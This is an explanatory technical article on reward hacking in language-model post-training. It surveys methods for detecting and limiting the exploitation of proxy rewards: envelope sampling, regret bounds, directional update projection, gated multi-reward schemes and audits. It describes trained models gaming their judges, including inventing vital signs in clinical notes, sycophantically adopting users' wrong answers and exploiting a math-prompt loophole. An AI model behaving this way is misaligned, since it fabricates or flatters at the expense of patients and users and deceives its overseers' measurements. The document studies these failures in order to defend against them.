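A trick that a policy uses on 5% of prompts is fairly easy to find, but one that the reference policy almost never uses is much harder, because checking the proxy on typical outputs shows no error. Training can still make such a trick common, even inside a small trust region.

### How a rare error takes over a policy

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, model this with one good output and K kinds of bad output. The true reward f is 0 for the good output and −1 for a bad one. The proxy g, here a *judge* such as a language model that grades answers, gives the good output 0 and a bad one γ, which is above zero. The reference policy produces a bad output with probability ε. After training against the judge with a KL penalty of weight τ, the share of bad outputs is

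ε exp(γ/τ) / [1 − ε + ε exp(γ/τ)]

Suppose that ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and τ = 0.1. Dandapanthula and colleagues call 1/τ the optimisation pressure, so the pressure times the margin γ is 10. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, the share of bad outputs rises from 0.1% to 96%, and the average true reward falls from −0.001 to −0.96. Yet the judge's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs is only 0.004.

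The trained policy is 6.4 nats from the reference, so a hard limit on KL divergence would have stopped it earlier. But a limit of 0.37 nats still lets the policy produce bad outputs 10% of the time, a hundred times as often as the reference does, and even a limit of 0.014 nats allows 1%. The limit caps how often the exploit occurs but not how much harm each instance does, so it protects least when errors are heavy-tailed.

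Labelling typical outputs is unlikely to reveal the problem. A sample of 100 outputs from the reference policy has a 90% chance of containing no bad ones, and confirming that the judge scores good outputs correctly leaves the judge unchanged. The task is harder if there are many kinds of bad output and each label corrects the judge only on the output it belongs to. With K = 100 and the other numbers as before, the theorem in Dandapanthula and colleagues implies that 71,000 labels on typical outputs would, with 95% probability, miss at least 12 kinds, which would make up at least 73% of the trained policy's outputs.

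### Choosing which outputs to label

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose *envelope sampling* as a way to find errors where training is likely to lead. For each output, the envelope gives the highest probability that training could assign to it under any reward close to the judge's. Dividing these probabilities by their sum gives the distribution from which to draw outputs for labelling.

Let s be the probability of an output under the policy trained against the current judge. The envelope's value at that output is

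s / [s + (1 − s) exp(−m(s)/τ)], with m(s) = min{M/√(s(1 − s)), S}

Here M limits the standard deviation of the judge's error under that policy, and S limits the difference between the judge's largest and smallest errors. In the example with one kind of bad output, s is 0.96 for the bad output and 0.04 for the good one. With M = 1 and S = 2, both envelope values are almost exactly 1, so the method draws each output about half the time and finds the bad one almost at once.

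In practice, developers train a policy against the unrepaired judge, sample outputs from it, and keep a random subset, with a higher chance of keeping the less likely ones. Experts label this subset, and the developers use the labels to correct the judge, then restart training from the reference policy. The reweighting matters when the judge overrates several bad outputs by different amounts, because the first policy may mostly produce the most overrated one and rarely produce the others.

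The method has a regret bound. *Regret* here is the shortfall, in true reward minus the KL penalty, compared with the policy that training on f itself would give. If r is the corrected judge and q is the distribution of labelled outputs, then

regret ≤ (C/2τ) × Var_q(f − r)

The variance measures the judge's remaining error on outputs like the labelled ones. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of an output's probability after training to its probability under q, for any reward on the straight line between r and f. C appears because training can make an output up to C times as common as it was among the labelled ones, and its error then counts up to C times as much.

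If the labels come from the reference policy and miss the bad output, the variance is 0.004 but C is about 957. The resulting bound of 19 is loose, since the actual regret is 1.6, but it is large enough to show that there is a problem. Envelope sampling minimizes the worst-case C, which is about 2 in this example. With a hundred kinds of bad output, about 1,540 envelope labels are enough to find them all with 95% probability.

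The guarantee assumes the true reward and the corrected judge both lie within the limits M and S set around the original judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that this assumption typically can't be verified. Checking it would require knowing the judge's errors on outputs nobody has labelled. The method can still work when the assumption fails. With S = 1, the true reward in the example would be outside the limits, but the envelope would still draw the bad output half the time.

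The method was tested on clinical notes that a four-billion-parameter model wrote from transcripts of medical visits. The judge rewarded completeness, including recorded vital signs, so the model could raise its score by inventing a pulse or blood pressure. Another language model rewrote the judge's grading instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so a random sample of eight would include no such notes about 88% of the time.

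| After 128 training updates | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the notes were hardly better than before training. The labels and quality scores came from a language model, not from physicians.

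A second experiment tested sycophancy, using a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. A model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and could choose only between the correct answer and the user's. It was wrong 3.1% of the time at first, and 37.7% after optimisation against the judge. The error rate was still above 33% with 256 labels on typical answers, but fell to 2.1% with 256 envelope labels. Finding all 116 possible answers took about 450 envelope draws, compared with more than 14,000 draws from the original model. A complete list is possible only because each question had two permitted answers.

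### Low average error with high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas, 2025) proves that the problem is much more general than this model. Its theorems concern the data distribution D on which a reward model learns. D is *safe* for a given error tolerance and regret limit if every reward model whose average error on D is within the tolerance leads to a policy whose regret is below the limit. Regret is how far a policy's true return falls short of the best possible return.

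Any distribution D that gives some probability to every action in every situation is safe if the tolerance is small enough. The required tolerance depends on the least likely case in D. A language model has so many possible answers that some have almost no probability, so training a reward model to a small enough tolerance could take infeasibly long.

If the tolerance is fixed instead, D is unsafe whenever some bad policy uses only situations and actions that are rare enough in D. Suppose a reward model is correct everywhere except on those actions, which it scores very highly. Its average error is small because D almost never includes them, but the bad policy is optimal under this reward model. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Its training data may contain many harmful answers with low scores, but none in which a cat emoji replaces every space.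 A reward model could score such answers highly without noticeably raising its average error.

A similar theorem covers regularised optimisation, such as optimisation with a KL penalty towards a reference policy. For any fixed penalty weight, D is still unsafe if a worst possible policy uses only actions that are sufficiently rare in D. This condition is stricter than the one without a penalty.

The rare-output model shows why. With τ = 0.1, a bad output grows from one in a thousand to 96% if the judge favours it by a margin of 1.0. For an output that starts at one in a million, reaching the same share takes a margin of 1.7. Making the output a thousand times rarer therefore raises the necessary margin by only 0.7, but it cuts the output's contribution to the judge's average error on reference outputs from 0.002 to less than 0.000003. This makes an exploitable error harder to detect when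 the output is rarer.

In some problems, no data distribution is safe. Suppose there are more than a thousand harmful answer styles that don't overlap, and the tolerance is 0.001. No matter how the developers divide their data, at least one style must have a probability below 0.001.

These worst-case results prove that a reward model with low error and harmful consequences can exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Lukas expects deep learning to do better than the worst case, as it does elsewhere. He leaves open how much these failures explain the errors seen in practice.

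### Limiting the damage or repairing the proxy

If the proxy is wrong, people should arguably work on correcting it instead of choosing a radius. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, acknowledge that staying near a reference policy can be useful, but object that it can suppress valuable improvement and hides "the deeper question of what objective should be optimized". The nail factory example supports this objection, since no radius corrects the nail count.

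Their own method changes the objective. It considers every reward whose scores for a prompt's answers differ from the proxy's by at most δ in total. For each of these rewards, it measures how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that reward, and it minimises the largest shortfall. Suppose three answers have proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 2. The method gives them probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A more familiar approach, which maximises the policy's lowest possible reward, would give the top two answers 0.5 each, ignoring the difference between their scores.

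In the experiment, a policy with half a billion parameters learned from one reward model while a separate, larger one supplied the "true" score. The method reached a peak true gain of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a common training algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Protecting the lowest reward reached only 0.79. At the new method's peak, the gain measured by the proxy was 2.53. The policy had become less exposed to the proxy's errors, but the method had not corrected them.

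This kind of hedging can also protect less than a trust region does. In the rare-output model, the judge ranks the bad output first. The exact solution of Wang and colleagues contains no reference policy, and it always gives the higher-ranked of two outputs a probability of at least one half, however large δ is. Their practical algorithm also still depends on distance, because it raises δ as the policy's KL divergence from the starting model grows.

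Envelope sampling comes closer to a real repair because it adds new information about f. But the theorems Lukas presents suggest that no repair is complete. If labelling finds 99 of the 100 kinds of bad output in the earlier example, the remaining kind still makes up 18% of the trained policy's outputs. A hard limit of 0.37 nats would hold it to about 5%. It therefore makes sense to repair the proxy first and keep a trust region for the errors that remain.

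### Restricting direction instead of distance

A trust region treats all policies at the same distance alike, although some directions are much more dangerous than others. If the nail factory starts from a = b = 0, the best mould at a = b = 1 and the mould with a = √2 and b = 0 are equally far away, so no radius can include one and exclude the other. Suppose earlier improvements had always raised the number and size of nails together. If the factory allowed only moves in that direction and maximised nail count, it would reach the best mould and stop there because the steel would run out.

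Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, apply this idea to a network's weights. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and record how each weight matrix changes. A singular value decomposition splits each change into directions, ordered by how much of the change they account for. During reinforcement learning, the method keeps only the part of each update G that lies along the top K directions:

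G′ = U A Uᵀ G

The columns of U are the trusted directions, and A is a diagonal matrix that gives more weight to the directions that mattered most in clean training.

The idea came from comparing a clean run with one that hacked its reward. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of change stayed fairly constant in the clean run, with an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In the hacking run, the similarity was about 0.2 lower.

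They then trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The true reward came from an evaluation without the loophole.

| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
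| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware training are other ways to stabilise learning. Runs using either method collapsed by the second epoch (pass through the training problems), as did ordinary training. All the runs used the same weak KL penalty.

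Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and claim only to delay hacking. With five or ten trusted directions, they report no hacking up to step 200. If their batch sizes count answers, two epochs end at about step 190, so the table stops just before step 200. Some of the benefit may come from the model moving less, because the projection removes much of each update and they don't compare models at equal distance from the starting model. The method also needs clean examples, and it can't exclude an exploit that lies along a trusted direction.

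### When several rewards compete

Developers often add a secondary reward, such as one for short answers, to a primary one for correct answers. The sum can be easy to exploit even if each reward measures something they want. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse a model in which a policy can aim for either reward. Suppose answers aimed at brevity are always short and 10% of them are correct, while answers aimed at correctness are correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. The summed reward averages 1.10 for the first kind of answer and 1.01 for the second, so training favours short answers that are mostly wrong.

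Their defence, *trust-anchored gating*, gives credit for the secondary reward only when the primary one is satisfied. With both rewards equal to 0 or 1, the combined reward is

R_primary × (1 + λ R_secondary)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, an answer earns 1 if it is short and correct, 0.5 if it is only correct, and 0 if it is only short. Aiming for brevity now earns 0.10 on average, and aiming for correctness earns about 0.51. Li and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of training, the policy then converges to aiming for correctness from any starting point. This holds only if correctness is the anchor, their term for the reward that controls the gate.

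To choose the anchor, they train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward for 300 steps and measure each copy's KL divergence per token from the starting model. The reward that moves the model least becomes the anchor. They reason that exploits are usually rare under the starting model, so a policy that adopts one moves far from that model. Copies trained on the secondary reward moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, and correctness became the anchor in every setting.

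A four-billion-parameter model trained on correctness alone solved 63.4% of mathematics problems within four attempts, with answers averaging 310 tokens. Adding a reward for brevity reduced this to 22.0%, with answers averaging 9 tokens. With the gated reward, the model solved 58.1%, with answers averaging 175 tokens. When the secondary reward was for negative answers, simply adding the two rewards led the model to give a negative answer every time and solve 4.1% of problems, compared with 63.2% under the gated reward.

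Distance works here as a diagnostic, but Li and colleagues warn that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true reward. Drift would also be low if the model couldn't learn the reward, or if it could exploit the reward with something it already does often. The gate also doesn't protect against errors in the anchor, such as program tests that a policy can exploit.

### What an auditor should measure

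The most useful measurement is the gap between proxy and true score on the outputs that optimisation selected. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, show that a check on random designs can mislead. They fitted two linear models in the same way to different samples of data. The models overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of random designs by more than a set tolerance. When each model was used to select the best of 1,000 designs, the first never overestimated the selected design by that much, while the second always did.

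If a proxy badly overestimates a fraction p of designs and the optimiser compares N of them, the chance that the N include at least one overestimated design is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this is 63%, and in the worst case the optimiser chooses such a design whenever one is present. Ma and Zhao therefore recommend repeating the whole selection process and measuring only the winner of each run. About 300 winners without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. To establish the same bound from random designs when N = 100, a check would have to show that p is below 0.0001, which takes about 30,000 measurements without a failure.

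Tests on three design problems covered 432 models and used 120 rounds of an audit that compares each winner with one fresh design. The rank correlation between the audit result and the actual loss from trusting the proxy was between 0.80 and 0.94. The correlation between R², a standard measure of accuracy, and that loss was as low as 0.33.

The equivalent for a language model is to collect complete answers from the trained policy and have people assess them. In the rare-output example, 96% of the trained policy's answers are bad, so a handful would reveal an error that might not appear in thousands of typical answers. This check could still miss an exploit that remains rare, because 300 sampled answers can all be good even if the failure rate is just under 1%.

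Ma and Zhao's analysis implies that an audit must not count the proxy's own scores as measurements, because in some cases a procedure that does so is certain to certify the wrong design. It also implies that an audit applies only to one trained proxy and one source of candidates. A policy in training changes its outputs with every update, so the audit needs repeating as training continues. When Ma and Zhao changed the mix of candidate designs, a fresh audit restored a valid guarantee in all 48 cases.

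Labels for the audit should also be separate from labels for repairing the proxy. In simulated design problems with a labelling budget for both, labelling the designs that the proxy rated highest required the most labels to obtain a certificate. In one case it took 1,800 training labels, compared with 600 for designs chosen at random. The search could settle on a misleading region and leave the best designs unexplored. Random labelling worked there because it reached the important designs often enough. It fails in the envelope-sampling experiments because the important outputs are so rare. The envelope avoids some of the danger of labelling only top-rated outputs by giving more weight to less likely outputs.

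An auditor should also check whether the solution lies on the edge of the region. If it does, the proxy was still rising when the limit stopped the search. That alone doesn't prove exploitation. In the earlier example with the proxy 2x and a start at x = 1, the search ends on the edge both at radius 1, which is ideal, and at radius 2, which is too large. Measuring f both halfway to the edge and at the edge distinguishes the two cases. Between those points, f rises from 3.75 to 4 at radius 1 but falls from 4 to 3 at radius 2, which shows that the larger radius let the search go too far.

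For a policy held at a fixed KL radius, the penalty weight gives similar information, because it equals the proxy gain available from one more nat of KL. If a retrained reward model overrates an odd output by ten points instead of one, the weight needed to hold the same radius rises tenfold. A sudden rise is a good reason to read some of the policy's answers, though the cause could be harmless, such as a larger scale for all the reward model's scores.

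The ratio of actual to predicted gain can give a warning before the true objective starts to fall. In the same example, successive steps of 0.5 have ratios of 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75. A test with a threshold of 0.25 would accept the first two steps, which both improve f, but the drop in the ratio between them suggests that the next step will reduce f. If the proxy and the true score use different scales, the ratio's trend is still informative, though its level means little. If the measurements are noisy, the ratio should be computed between checkpoints that are farther apart.

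The ratio for the total gain since the reference point is also useful, because it turns negative exactly when reward hacking, as defined here, begins. In the example, it falls from 0.75 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0, then turns negative on the fifth step. The single-step ratio turns negative on the third step, when f is still 0.75 above its starting value.
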